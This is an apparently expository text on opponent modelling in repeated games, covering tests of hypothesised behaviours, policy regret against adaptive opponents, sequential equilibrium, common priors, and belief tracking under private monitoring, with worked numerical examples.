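The player's belief reflects only how well the policies on the list fit the evidence relative to one another, so the player can become almost certain of one policy even if all of them are wrong. Suppose the agent in the guessing game tosses a fair coin instead of following the A-policy or the B-policy, and plays A in 55 of 100 rounds. If the player assumes that the policy never changes, the ten extra As favour the A-policy by 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one. Yet the A-policy should have produced about 80 As, and 55 is more than six standard deviations below that.

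In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) study when a player can trust such beliefs. A hypothesised behaviour can be any program that turns the history into action probabilities. If the agent's true behaviour is fixed and among the hypotheses, and the player starts by giving every hypothesis a nonzero probability, Bayes' rule eventually leads to correct predictions.

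A model can make correct predictions without identifying the agent's behaviour. In one example, the agent cooperates after the player cooperates. After the player defects, the agent starts defecting forever with probability 0.1 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under the other. If the agent starts doing so after the player's first defection, belief in the second hypothesis rises from 1/2 to 5/6 and stays there, because both hypotheses now predict permanent defection.

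Bayes' rule can fail completely if the agent picks a new behaviour in each round and the player assumes a fixed one. If the hypotheses are "always A" and "always B", one action of each kind rules out both. Albrecht and colleagues therefore consider adding up the probabilities of the observed actions under each hypothesis, instead of multiplying them. If the agent picks each behaviour half of the time, this correctly gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%.

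But adding can also fail where multiplying works. Suppose the agent always plays A, and the alternative hypothesis is that it plays A half of the time. The two sums grow by 1 and 0.5 per round, so belief in the true behaviour settles at 2/3 instead of approaching 1. Albrecht and colleagues prove that adding gives the right answer if, in the long run, the hypotheses almost never predict the same action and almost never predict randomised play. An information state machine doesn't need this condition because its update accounts for possible switches, but the player must know the switching probabilities.

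#### Wrong hypotheses that do no harm

A player may succeed even if every behaviour on its list is wrong. Suppose an agent alternates between L and R, starting with L, and the player must match its action once. The player's list has two behaviours, always playing R and repeating L, R, R. Each gives the wrong prediction about half of the time, but both correctly predict R in the second round, so the player completes the task by then.

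If the only hypothesis is R, L, R, L, the player chooses the wrong action in every round and never finishes. Albrecht and colleagues call a list of hypotheses "critical" if it can make the player keep choosing actions that cannot succeed, always expecting that they will. The error is easy to detect here because the hypothesis gives the agent's first action a probability of zero. Adding a method that learns the agent's behaviour during play would also free the player from this cycle.

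Albrecht and colleagues compare two versions of the game to find out when wrong hypotheses are good enough. The player knows the agent's true behaviour in one version and relies on its hypotheses in the other. They look for a way to group the game's states so that, from every state in a group, both versions have the same probability of moving to any given group. If such a grouping exists and keeps finished states separate from unfinished ones, the player is equally likely to complete the task within any given number of rounds in both versions.

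Existing software can check a proposed grouping, but setting up the comparison requires knowing the true behaviour. The method is therefore more useful for testing a list on simulated agents than for judging an unknown opponent. It also covers only task completion, so it does not guarantee good payoffs in a game such as the prisoner's dilemma.

#### A statistical test during play

During play, the player needs to check whether a hypothesis could have produced the observed actions at all. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019) distinguishes this check from model selection, which compares two or more models. The player can test each hypothesis separately or test the average of their predictions, weighted by its belief in each hypothesis.

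The test by Albrecht and colleagues works as follows:

1. For each past round, draw an action that the agent might have taken if the hypothesis were true. Together these form a simulated record.
2. Score the real and simulated records by how well they fit the hypothesis.
3. After each round, subtract the simulated score from the real one, and average these differences over the game so far.
4. Put other simulated records, for example 50 of them, in place of the real one to learn how large the average difference becomes by chance. Fit a curve to the results. The curve may be lopsided, as the differences often are early in the game.
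5. Reject the hypothesis if the curve's height at the real difference is less than 1% of its peak.

One score divides the probability the model gave the observed action by the probability it gave the most likely action, then averages the result over rounds. Under the A-policy, which plays A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, an A scores 1 and a B scores 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. An agent that chose by tossing a coin and played 55 As and 45 Bs would average 0.66, whereas an agent that followed the A-policy would be expected to average 0.85.

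The 1% in the last step is a fraction of the normal curve's peak height, not the usual chance of a false alarm. The curve falls to that height about three standard deviations from the centre, and only about 0.25% of results lie further out. However, a player who repeats the test every round has many chances to reject a correct hypothesis.

Albrecht and colleagues first tested the method on agents that ignored the other player and chose actions using a random sequence of probability distributions. They ran 1,000 games of 10,000 rounds, half of them with a correct hypothesis. With suitable scores, the test was right in nearly 100% of rounds, even when the agent had 20 actions. A score based only on overall action frequencies did very badly, because in the long run all these agents played every action about equally often.

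The results were worse for agents that reacted to the player. The test usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. Some agents were decision trees that chose actions based on the player's last three moves, and ordinary play might reach only part of a tree. If a hypothesis is wrong only about the unreached part, no test of the observed actions can detect the error. The test did much better when the player moved at random, especially against decision trees. It remained relatively weak against neural networks, some of which differed only slightly in their action probabilities.

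A rejection shows that the hypothesis is wrong but does not supply a better one. The player can try another list, learn a model from the recorded behaviour, or fall back on a strategy with a good worst-case result.

### A wrong switching rate

The model may have the right policies but assume the wrong rate of switching between them. In the guessing game, the player can check the rate by counting how often the agent repeats its last action. If the agent keeps its policy with probability q, the expected share of repeats is 0.32 + 0.36q, or 55% for q = 0.65 and 61% for q = 0.8. The player needs roughly 350 rounds before that difference exceeds two standard errors.

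Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues prove a bound on the damage. Suppose the player built a machine with tracking error λ for one table of switching probabilities, but the agent follows another. For each policy, add up the absolute differences between the two tables' probabilities for the next policy, and let d be the largest of these sums. Let t_max and t_min be the larger and smaller of the two tables' smallest entries. With α_max and α_sum as before, define

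L = (1 − n t_max) α_max / (t_min α_sum),

using the observation that gives the largest value. If every entry in both tables is positive and L is below 1, the machine's labels stay within

(λ + d) / (1 − L)

of the exact belief under the agent's actual table. The printed theorem names the assumed table at this point, but the proof is about the actual one.

The bound is loose even if the assumed table is correct. Then d is 0 and the bound is λ / (1 − L), although the labels are already known to stay within λ. The proof adds a new error of λ in every round without using the limit that the edge checks already place on the accumulated error.

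A more direct argument avoids this. Consider the two exact beliefs a player would have under the assumed and actual tables. They start out equal. In each round, the old distance between them shrinks to at most L times its size, and the difference between the tables adds at most d, so the distance never exceeds d / (1 − L). The label is within λ of the first belief, which puts it within

λ + d / (1 − L)

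of the second. The next table compares both bounds with the largest actual error of the three-state machine, which assumes a persistence of 0.65 and has λ = 0.1.

| Agent's actual persistence | Bound in the theorem | Bound from the direct argument | Largest actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | none, since L = 1.2 | none, since L = 1.2 | 0.33 |

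Even the largest of these errors does not lower the player's payoff in this game, because at all three rates the best guess under the exact belief is also the agent's last action. At a persistence of 0.95 the error would reduce it, because a longer memory then gives a higher payoff, as shown earlier.

The obvious remedy is to estimate the switching rate and rebuild the machine. If the construction fails at the true rate, the player can assume more switching and simulate an agent that switches at the true rate to judge how much the assumption hurts. This simulation is more informative here than either bound.

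### Too few states or too many

A machine with too few states merges histories that lead to different behaviour. If it has too many, each state gets few observations, and the player mistakes chance patterns for the agent's habits. To tell these problems apart, the player can learn the machine from some of the recorded games and measure its prediction error on the rest.

For example, suppose an agent chooses A or B by copying the player's last guess with probability 0.8, and the player guesses at random. The player learns from 320 rounds, using one state for each possible sequence of its own last K guesses. In each state, it estimates the probability of A as the frequency of A observed in that state. The error is the average squared difference between this estimate and the agent's actual choice, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B.

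If the true probability of A in a state is p and the state has v visits, the expected error is p(1 − p)(1 − 1/v) on the training data and p(1 − p)(1 + 1/v) on new data. With visits spread evenly over the states, this gives:

| Guesses remembered, K | States | Error on training data | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.249 | 0.251 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.159 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.156 | 0.164 |
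| 5 | 32 | 0.144 | 0.176 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.128 | 0.192 |

With one state, the training and held-out errors are both high and almost equal, and adding a state reduces both, which is a sign that one state is too few. The 64-state machine has the lowest training error, but its held-out error is well above the minimum, which suggests it has too many states. The player should choose the two-state machine. If it had looked only at the training data, it would have chosen the 64-state machine, the worst of the four larger machines.

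Extra states in an information state machine don't fit chance patterns in the data, because they are calculated from known policies. Overfitting is more likely in the list of policies, especially with as few recordings as in the surgery tests. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues think the larger machines in the furniture and surgery tests helped so little because even the looser values of λ were small. If so, a larger λ would save time with little loss.

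Held-out data can't reveal every error. If the player cooperated in all the recorded games, a model that represents a grim-trigger player as a constant cooperator will predict the held-out games perfectly.

### An opponent that responds to the player

If a model predicts well until the player starts to act on it, the opponent may be responding to the player's policy. To check, the player can temporarily change its policy and compare the opponent's action frequencies in the same states before and after the change.

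Regret, the usual measure of a learner's performance, hides this problem. It is the difference between what the learner earned and what the best fixed policy would have earned against the same opponent moves. A player who defects against grim trigger for 100 rounds has no regret by this measure, because defecting is the best reply to each move the opponent made. Policy regret also accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to the other policy. Constant cooperation would have earned 300 instead of 104, so the player's policy regret is 196.

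Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study policy regret in games that consist of many episodes. In each episode, the opponent chooses its policy in response to the learner's policies so far, including the current one. They prove that learning can be very hard in three cases:

- If the opponent's memory is unlimited, policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, so the learner never catches up. The opponent in the proof remembers the learner's very first policy.
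- If memory is limited but the opponent's rule for responding can change between episodes, the learner may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. This is true even for an opponent that ignores the learner and uses only a small set of policies.
- If the rule is fixed and depends only on the learner's current policy, the learner may still have to try nearly all its policies. With two actions, five states and ten steps per episode, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵.

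The last case is hard because the opponent may react completely differently to two almost identical policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that if two of the learner's policies agree on what to do in a certain state at a certain step, the opponent responds to both in the same way there. They call such an opponent "consistent", which differs from the earlier senses of the word. In the example, the learner now needs to learn only 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 responses, one for each combination of step, state and action.

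Under this condition, policy regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes halve the average regret per episode. If the opponent remembers several of the learner's policies, the learner must repeat each policy until the older ones have dropped out of the opponent's memory. The algorithms need a manageable amount of data, but the computation is not manageable because they still search through all the learner's policies.

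An opponent that plans ahead can violate the condition because it is rational, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that the condition is natural for a self-interested opponent. The best response at one step often depends on what the learner will do later. For example, a guard who expects a thief to leave by the back door may go there early, even if the thief's current move looks the same as always.

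*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the result to games with private observations. The opponent's response may now change gradually as the learner's expected action changes, though it still can't depend on the learner's later plans. The learner's observations must also reveal enough about the hidden state. The algorithm picks a policy using the most favourable model that fits the data, and keeps it for a period that can double each time but ends early if new data refute the model. Arora proves that policy regret again grows with the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

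The difficulty remains even when the other agent is willing to cooperate. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner in a repeated game, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy. A player therefore needs some assumption about how its partner adapts, and the problem changes again if both players are learning at once.

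### An opponent that misleads the model

An opponent who knows how the player's model works can choose actions that give the player a false belief. In the guessing game, the three-state machine always leads the player to guess the opponent's last action, so the opponent can alternate between A and B and make the player lose 1 in every round.

This trick is easy to detect. Under the model, the action changes in only 44.6% of rounds, so ten changes in a row have a probability of about 0.0003. A more patient opponent could change its action in 55% of rounds. The player then loses only 0.1 per round, but it takes about 210 rounds for the change rate to exceed the predicted rate by three standard errors. By then the player has lost about 21, twice as much as in ten rounds against the cruder opponent.

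An opponent can also behave as predicted while little is at stake, then deviate once when the stakes are high. A statistical test can't prevent the resulting loss, because there is no unusual behaviour to detect beforehand. The player can protect itself only by limiting how much it can lose if the model is wrong, as in safe exploitation.

First moves are especially useful for shaping another player's beliefs. Albrecht and colleagues ran experiments on 78 two-player games with two actions per player. The modelling player had a list of possible behaviours for the other player, which always included the true one. It often identified the true behaviour within three to five rounds, yet its initial beliefs still affected its long-run payoffs. Different initial beliefs led to different opening moves, which changed how the other player modelled it and adapted to it. The modelling player got consistently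 higher payoffs when it initially assigned more probability to the behaviours that would benefit it most than when it assigned equal probability to every behaviour on its list.

Some opponents benefit from being modelled correctly. Chakraborty and Stone include one called Bully in their tests. In the game of chicken, each player can yield or hold firm. Each earns 3 if both yield and 1 if both hold firm. If only one holds firm, that player earns 4 and the other earns 2. Bully always holds firm, so a player who predicts this yields and earns 2 instead of 1, while Bully earns 4. Testing the model's predictions will not reveal a fault, because the predictions are correct.

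Modelling the other player's beliefs can help, but a deceiver who reasons at a higher level than those models allow can plan around them. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) therefore adds anomaly detection to the interactive POMDP. The player can then stop relying on its model when the opponent's behaviour no longer fits it, even if it has no model that explains the deception.

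## Consistency when every player knows the strategies in play

In an equilibrium, every player models all the others. Each player's beliefs must fit the strategies everyone follows, and each player's strategy must be a best response given those beliefs, so game theorists test strategies and beliefs together.

### Sequential equilibrium

An information set is a group of histories that a player can't tell apart when it has to act. To judge whether an action there is optimal, we need to know how likely the player thinks each of these histories is. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, therefore define an equilibrium as a set of strategies together with a belief at every information set. A sequential equilibrium meets two conditions:

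- **Sequential rationality.** At every information set, the player's strategy for the rest of the game is optimal, given its belief and the other players' strategies.
- **Consistency.** There is a sequence of strategies that give every action a positive probability and approach the equilibrium strategies, and the Bayesian beliefs under them approach the equilibrium beliefs.

The consistency condition uses a limit to handle information sets that the players never reach in equilibrium, where Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs. Beliefs at these information sets still matter because they affect what a player would do there, which may be why the others avoid them.

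A weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium keeps sequential rationality but requires Bayes' rule only at information sets that the players reach with positive probability. Elsewhere a player may believe anything. "Perfect Bayesian equilibrium" without "weak" usually implies further restrictions on these beliefs, but authors differ on which.

Larionov (2024), in *Lecture # 7*, gives an example with three players in which the two definitions disagree. Player 1 can play L, which ends the game and pays the players 2, 0 and 0. If player 1 plays R, player 2 chooses T or B, and player 3 then chooses l or r without seeing player 2's choice. The payoffs after R are:

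| Player 2's choice | Player 3 plays l | Player 3 plays r |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |

If they play R, B and r, everyone earns 3. But L, B and l is also a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Since player 1 plays L, player 3 never gets to move and may believe anything about player 2's choice. If player 3 assigns T probability μ, l earns it 2μ + (1 − μ) = 1 + μ, and r earns it μ + 3(1 − μ) = 3 − 2μ. Player 3 is therefore willing to play l if μ is at least 2/3. Player 1 would then earn only 1 by playing R, so it plays L and earns 2.

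Player 3's belief is implausible because player 2 earns more from B than from T whatever player 3 does. The consistency condition rules it out. Suppose player 1 plays R by mistake with a small probability x, and player 2 plays T by mistake with a small probability q. If player 3 gets to move, Bayes' rule gives T a probability of

xq / (xq + x(1 − q)) = q.

The probability x cancels, so it doesn't matter how rarely player 1 plays R. As q approaches zero, so does the probability player 3 assigns to T. Player 3 must then play r, which makes R worth 3 to player 1, so the equilibrium with L no longer holds.

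Every finite game in which the players forget nothing has at least one sequential equilibrium, and every sequential equilibrium is also a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

### Where the limit leaves beliefs open

The limit doesn't always determine a belief. In another of Larionov's examples, player 1 can choose A, which pays both players 2, or one of two other actions, here called X and Y. If player 1 doesn't choose A, player 2 has to respond without knowing which of the two it chose:

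| Player 1's choice | Player 2 plays l | Player 2 plays r |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Y | 1, 0 | 4, 1 |

Player 1 always earns more from Y than from X. Yet in one sequential equilibrium, player 1 chooses A because player 2 would respond with l. If player 1 is three times as likely to choose X by mistake as Y, player 2 gives X a probability of 3/4, however rare the mistakes are. Given that belief, player 2 expects to earn more from l than from r.

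The result changes if player 1 first decides whether to take A and only then chooses between X and Y. Once it turns down A, its best choice is Y. Player 2 therefore expects Y and plays r, so player 1 can get 4 by turning down A. Both versions have the same possible outcomes, but A is part of a sequential equilibrium only in the version with a single decision.

*Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2026) proposes a stricter definition that accepts a set of strategies only if they form a sequential equilibrium with every consistent set of beliefs. The equilibrium with A fails this test because player 2 could also consistently believe that player 1 chose Y, and would then play r. Milchtaich also replaces the sequences of mistakes with a simpler condition that works for games with a continuum of actions.

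Consistent beliefs can also be hard to interpret. In *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed that sometimes no single conjecture about the opponents' strategies can explain such beliefs, contrary to Kreps and Wilson's earlier claim.

### Beliefs that come from a common prior

Harsanyi used the word "consistent" in another sense. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III*, he calls the players' beliefs mutually consistent if they are all conditional probabilities derived from one basic distribution. Game theorists now call this distribution a common prior. The type space for Ann and Bob's private readings had one.

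Now suppose Ann still thinks each reading is right with probability 0.8, but Bob thinks the probability is 0.9, and each knows the other's view. Both of Ann's types, "read a" and "read b", still think the readings match with probability 0.68, so any prior that produces her beliefs must give a match that probability. Any prior that produces Bob's beliefs must give a match probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. No distribution can do both, so there is no common prior.

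This disagreement allows a bet from which both players expect to gain. Ann pays Bob 1 if the readings match, and Bob pays Ann 3 if they differ. Ann expects 3 × 0.32 − 0.68 = 0.28, and Bob expects 0.82 − 3 × 0.18 = 0.28, whatever their readings. A go-between could charge each of them 0.1 to arrange the bet and earn 0.2 for certain. Lehrer and Samet (2014), in *Belief consistency and trade consistency*, review the general theorem that a finite type space has a common prior exactly when no bet offers every player an expected gain at every type. With infinitely many types, such bets may be impossible even without a common prior.

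Economists disagree about whether it is reasonable to require a common prior. Hanson (2006) attributes to Robert Aumann the argument for requiring one, which is that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. On this view, Ann and Bob must have seen different evidence about the accuracy of the readings, and a complete model would include that evidence in their types. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept personal utilities but are reluctant to accept truly personal probabilities.

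Another objection is that the players may never have been in a position to share a prior. In *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, Hellman and Pintér (2025) contrast card games, which have a real stage before the deal when players could bet on the cards, with models whose types only describe what people happen to believe. In those models, the earlier stage is "at most a fiction". Hellman and Pintér define consistency as the absence of bets from which nobody expects to lose and somebody expects to gain. They show that with infinitely many types, a probability distribution can't always represent this kind of consistency, and they prefer the term "consistency of beliefs" to "common prior".

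A finite model can have an equilibrium without a common prior. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) proves that equilibria exist in a wide class of games without common priors, under a condition that finite type sets always meet. A modeller can therefore give Ann and Bob different probability tables, but they will then probably accept bets like the one above.

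### When each player runs a machine the other can't see

Suppose two players play a game repeatedly and each knows which finite-state machine the other runs. If both could see all the moves, each could track the other's state exactly. Under private monitoring, each player sees only its own actions and a private, noisy outcome, so it has to form a belief about the other's current state.

Bayes' rule always applies if every combination of outcomes is possible after every combination of actions. Many private histories lead a player to the same state of its own machine but leave it with different beliefs about the state of the other player's machine. Confirming an equilibrium is difficult because one has to check that the player wants to follow its machine after every one of these histories.

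*Beliefs and Private Monitoring* (Phelan and Skrzypacz, 2008) solves this problem by computing the set of beliefs that can occur in each state. The other player's future actions depend only on its machine's current state, so a belief about that state is all the player needs from its own history.

#### The partnership game

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two partners each cooperate or defect. The joint outcome is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.55 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. Each partner sees only a private result, which differs from the joint outcome with probability ε, independently of the other partner's result. A good private result adds 1 to a partner's payoff, cooperating subtracts 0.4, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

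In this game, a tit-for-tat player cooperates after a good private result and defects after a bad one. The machine has a reward state R, in which the player cooperates, and a punishment state P, in which the player defects.

Let g be the probability the player gives to a good joint outcome, based on its own action and its belief about the other's state. After a good private result, the player's new belief that the other is in state R is

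[g(1 − ε)² + (1 − g)ε²] / [g(1 − ε) + (1 − g)ε].

After a bad result it is

ε(1 − ε) / [gε + (1 − g)(1 − ε)].

For example, suppose ε is 0.025 and a player cooperates and is sure that the other does too. If the player gets a bad result, it still assigns probability 0.024 / 0.12 = 0.20 to the other having seen a good one.

#### Computing the possible beliefs

The method works as follows:

1. Start by allowing every belief in every state of the player's machine.
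2. Update the most extreme beliefs in each state for every action the player might take and every result it might see. Assign each new belief to the state the machine would move to.
3. For each state, take the smallest convex set that contains these new beliefs. With a two-state opponent, this is an interval.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sets stop changing.
5. At each extreme belief in the final sets, check that the player would not gain by deviating once and then returning to its machine.

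Updating only the extreme beliefs is enough, because Bayes' rule turns a mixture of two beliefs into a mixture of their updated versions. The fifth step covers all other beliefs because the gain from a deviation is linear in the belief. If a deviation brings no gain at either end of an interval of beliefs, it brings none in between. A standard result for repeated games implies that checking single deviations is enough.

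For tit-for-tat with ε = 0.025, the intervals settle quickly:

| Repetition | Belief that the other is in R, for a player in R | Belief that the other is in R, for a player in P |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.921 to 0.972 | 0.035 to 0.203 |
| 2 | 0.923 to 0.972 | 0.036 to 0.189 |

More repetitions don't change these figures to three decimal places.

#### Checking the incentives

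Let m be the player's belief that the other player is in R. Cooperating raises the probability of a good joint outcome by 0.35 if the other player cooperates and by 0.25 if the other player defects, so the expected increase is 0.25 + 0.1m.

A good joint outcome is worth 0.95 more to the player in the current round than a bad one, because it raises the chance of a good private result from 0.025 to 0.975. It is worth another 0.2985 in later rounds, because it makes mutual cooperation more likely. The player should therefore cooperate if

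1.2485 × (0.25 + 0.1m) ≥ 0.4,

which means that m must be at least 0.704. Every possible belief in state R is above this threshold, and every possible belief in state P is below it. Tit-for-tat can therefore be an equilibrium.

Whether following tit-for-tat is an equilibrium also depends on how the game starts. If both players follow it for a long time, they are both in R 65.9% of the time, both in P 26.4% of the time, and in each of the two mixed cases 3.8% of the time. Suppose a device draws the starting states with these probabilities, and each player learns only its own state. A player in R then starts with a belief of 0.945 that the other is in R, and a player in P starts with a belief of 0.127. Both beliefs lie inside the intervals, so following tit-for-tat from there is an equilibrium.

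Phelan and Skrzypacz can also check all starting beliefs at once. They begin with the beliefs at which following the machine is best in the current round, then repeatedly remove any belief that some result could move outside the remaining set. For tit-for-tat, this leaves beliefs of at least 0.704 for a player in state R and at most 0.704 for a player in state P. The players can therefore both start in R, or both in P, knowing each other's state. They can't knowingly start in different states, because the player in R would expect the other to defect and would not want to cooperate.

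With ε = 0.04, tit-for-tat fails from every starting point. Private results are now less informative about what the other player saw, and beliefs in state R range from 0.883 to 0.955. Cooperation is also worth less, so the threshold rises to 0.918, and after some histories a player in R would rather defect. Repeating the calculation for other values of ε shows that, with these payoffs, tit-for-tat can be an equilibrium only if the error rate is below about 3.8%.

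The check can rule out a strategy only if the computed belief sets are the same for every nonempty set of starting beliefs. Phelan and Skrzypacz prove that this condition holds for tit-for-tat here, because each update brings any two beliefs closer together.

#### Other machines

In the partnership game, grim trigger cooperates until the player's first bad result and then defects forever. With ε = 0.025, it is an equilibrium only if both players start by defecting. A player in the punishment state can test the other by cooperating. If good results follow, the player's belief that the other is still cooperating can rise to almost 0.927. But defecting is best only when that belief is at most 0.268, so the player would no longer want to follow grim trigger.

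Private results can also make an equilibrium possible. In Phelan and Skrzypacz's coordination game, two players each choose between ballet and hockey. They want to make the same choice but have different favourites. Each repeats its last choice after a good result and switches after a bad one. If they choose differently, there is a 90% chance that exactly one of them gets a bad result. Only that player switches, so they make the same choice in the next round. If both usually saw the same result, they would usually both switch or both repeat their choices, and the strategy would no longer be an equilibrium.

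*Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) describes a two-state machine, due to Ely and Välimäki, that randomises so that the other player is indifferent between the two states of their own machine. Following the machine is then a best response whatever a player believes about the other's state, so the equilibrium is called belief-free. It gives the highest average payoff of any such equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. If two firms meet in M markets and each runs a separate copy of the machine in every market, each firm's combined machine has 2ᴹ states.

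### Good tracking does not make an equilibrium

The partnership game shows how equilibrium consistency differs from tracking consistency. Tit-for-tat's two states, R and P, can also be used to track the other player's state. With ε = 0.025 and the randomly drawn starting states, labeling R with a belief of 0.95 that the other player is in R, and P with a belief of 0.11, gives an error of at most 0.08. With ε = 0.04, labels of 0.92 and 0.16 give an error of at most 0.11, as long as the beliefs stay within the computed intervals. Tracking is only slightly less accurate at the higher ε, but tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium.

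Tracking consistency requires a machine to track a belief, whatever strategies produced that belief. A modeller can check it without knowing the agent's payoffs. Under equilibrium consistency, the beliefs must also fit the strategies in play. If one player changes its strategy, the others' beliefs must change too, and their old strategies may no longer be optimal. Equilibrium consistency doesn't limit memory. In the tit-for-tat equilibrium, the exact belief can take infinitely many values, even though two states are enough to choose the right action.

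### A public belief that everyone can compute

The method of Phelan and Skrzypacz tests a proposed strategy. Finding one is harder because strategies and beliefs depend on each other. Suppose Bob has a strong or a weak hand with equal probability. He always bets with a strong hand and bluffs with probability x when his hand is weak. After a bet, anyone who knows this strategy should believe that his hand is strong with probability

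0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5x) = 1 / (1 + x).

After Bob bets, Ann's belief that he has a strong hand is 1 if he never bluffs, 0.8 if he bluffs a quarter of the time, and 0.5 if he always does. This belief determines whether Ann will call, which determines whether Bob should bluff.

Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, simplify this problem by separating what everyone knows from what only one player knows. In their model, each player sees its own private state. Everyone sees a public state, all past actions and some noisy observations of the private states. Anyone can compute a public belief about the private states from this common information and the strategies.

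The public belief ends the regress of beliefs about beliefs. Ouyang and colleagues assume that the random events behind the different private states are independent, so Ann learns nothing about Bob's hand from her own. Her belief about his hand is then the public belief, which Bob can compute too. This would not work directly for Ann and Bob's private readings, because each player's reading is evidence about the other's.

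Ouyang and colleagues then look for perfect Bayesian equilibria based on this public belief. For a game with a fixed number of rounds, they can work backwards:

1. For every possible public belief in the last round, find a rule for each player that maps its private state to an action, such that each rule is a best response to the others.
2. In the round before, find rules that are best responses when the players use those same rules to update the public belief.
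3. Continue back to the first round.

The circular problem remains, but the players can solve it one round at a time instead of for the whole game at once. Ouyang and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists for a subclass of these games. In games where private information doesn't affect anyone's later payoffs, actions don't serve as signals. The public belief then doesn't depend on the strategies, so the players can compute it first. Sang and Maheshwari rely on a similar independence when they truncate histories.

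Working backwards still requires a solution for every possible public belief, and there are infinitely many of these.

### Replacing the beliefs with a finite set

One way to make the problem finite is to solve it only for selected beliefs. *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation* (Hammar and Alpcan, 2026) does this for games between two opponents in which only one side has incomplete information. For example, a network operator may have to infer from security alerts how many computers an attacker controls, while the attacker already knows the number. The attacker also sees the alerts and the operator's actions, so it can compute the operator's belief, and there is no regress of beliefs about beliefs.

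Their method chooses a finite set of representative beliefs and assigns every other belief to the nearest one. It gives each representative belief an initial value, then improves these values by repeatedly solving a one-round game at each belief. The rewards in this game include the discounted values of possible next beliefs. The operator's next belief depends on both the attacker's strategy and the alerts, so the calculation keeps beliefs and strategies consistent with each other.

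Hammar and Alpcan prove that the computed value of any belief is wrong by at most

e / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and e is the largest difference between the true values of any two beliefs assigned to the same representative. In their experiments γ is 0.99, so a difference of 0.1 within a group allows an error of up to 10. With a fine enough grid of representative beliefs, the error approaches zero.

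They compare their method with heuristic search value iteration, the only earlier method they consider reliable for such games. They tested both methods on three games, each in four sizes. The table gives the average time each method needed to reach an error of 10 or less.

| Game | Representative beliefs | Heuristic search |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an intruder in a network | 7 s | 11 s |
| Searching for an evader on a grid | 35 s | 154 s |
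| Patrolling a set of targets | 56 s | 322 s |

Averaged over the three games, the new method takes about a fifth of the time. However, an error of 10 is easy to meet in at least one game. In the smallest version of the network game, all values lie between about −24 and −16, so always guessing −20 would be enough. Heuristic search also reached slightly lower errors in the end.

An even grid quickly becomes too large as the number of hidden states grows. With steps of 0.1, it has 11 beliefs for two states but 1,001 for five. A network with 500 computers has 501 states, one for each possible number of compromised computers, and the grid would have about 3 × 10²⁰ beliefs. Hammar and Alpcan solve this game with only 100 representative beliefs, all limited to the attacker controlling either no computers or one. They chose these beliefs because the main uncertainty in the game is between those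 two possibilities.

Heuristic search can't handle a game of this size, so the researchers compared their method with neural fictitious self-play, a reinforcement learning method. The representative beliefs produced less exploitable strategies in less time. Exploitability was estimated by training opponents against the strategies, so a stronger opponent might still find a weakness. The error bound can't be used here because computing e requires the true values.

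### Learning an equilibrium with internal memory states

In *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Yang and Doan (2026) limit the players' memories instead. They study potential games, in which a single function measures how much any player gains by changing its own policy. Teams with a shared reward are one example. Each player has two finite memories, one for the common information and one for its own. The update rules are fixed in advance. For example, a rule might keep the last two observations.

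The players learn which actions to take in each memory state. In every iteration, they all simultaneously shift probability towards actions that do better than average against the others' current policies. The aim is an equilibrium among policies that use these memories, not among all policies.

Yang and Doan bound the most that any player could gain by deviating, averaged over T iterations. The bound has two parts. One is proportional to 1/√T, so four times as many iterations halve it. The other comes from the limited memory and doesn't shrink with more training:

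2√2 φ / (1 − β) × √(d² + 3Mnd / (a(1 − β))).

Here φ is the largest value of the potential function in one round, β is the discount factor and n is the number of players. The memory error d is the largest total variation distance between the belief based on all common information and the belief based on its finite summary. M is large if the players rarely visit some memory states, and a is small if they rarely choose the best action in some state.

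Even a small memory error makes this bound very weak. Suppose there are two players, β = 0.9, the potential is between 0 and 1 per round, and M and a both have their best possible value of 1. With d = 0.01, the memory term is about 22, although no player could gain more than 10 by deviating. d would have to be about 0.0000002 to bring the term below 0.1. The proof also assumes that the players know exactly how much better or worse than average each action is, which in practice they would have to estimate.

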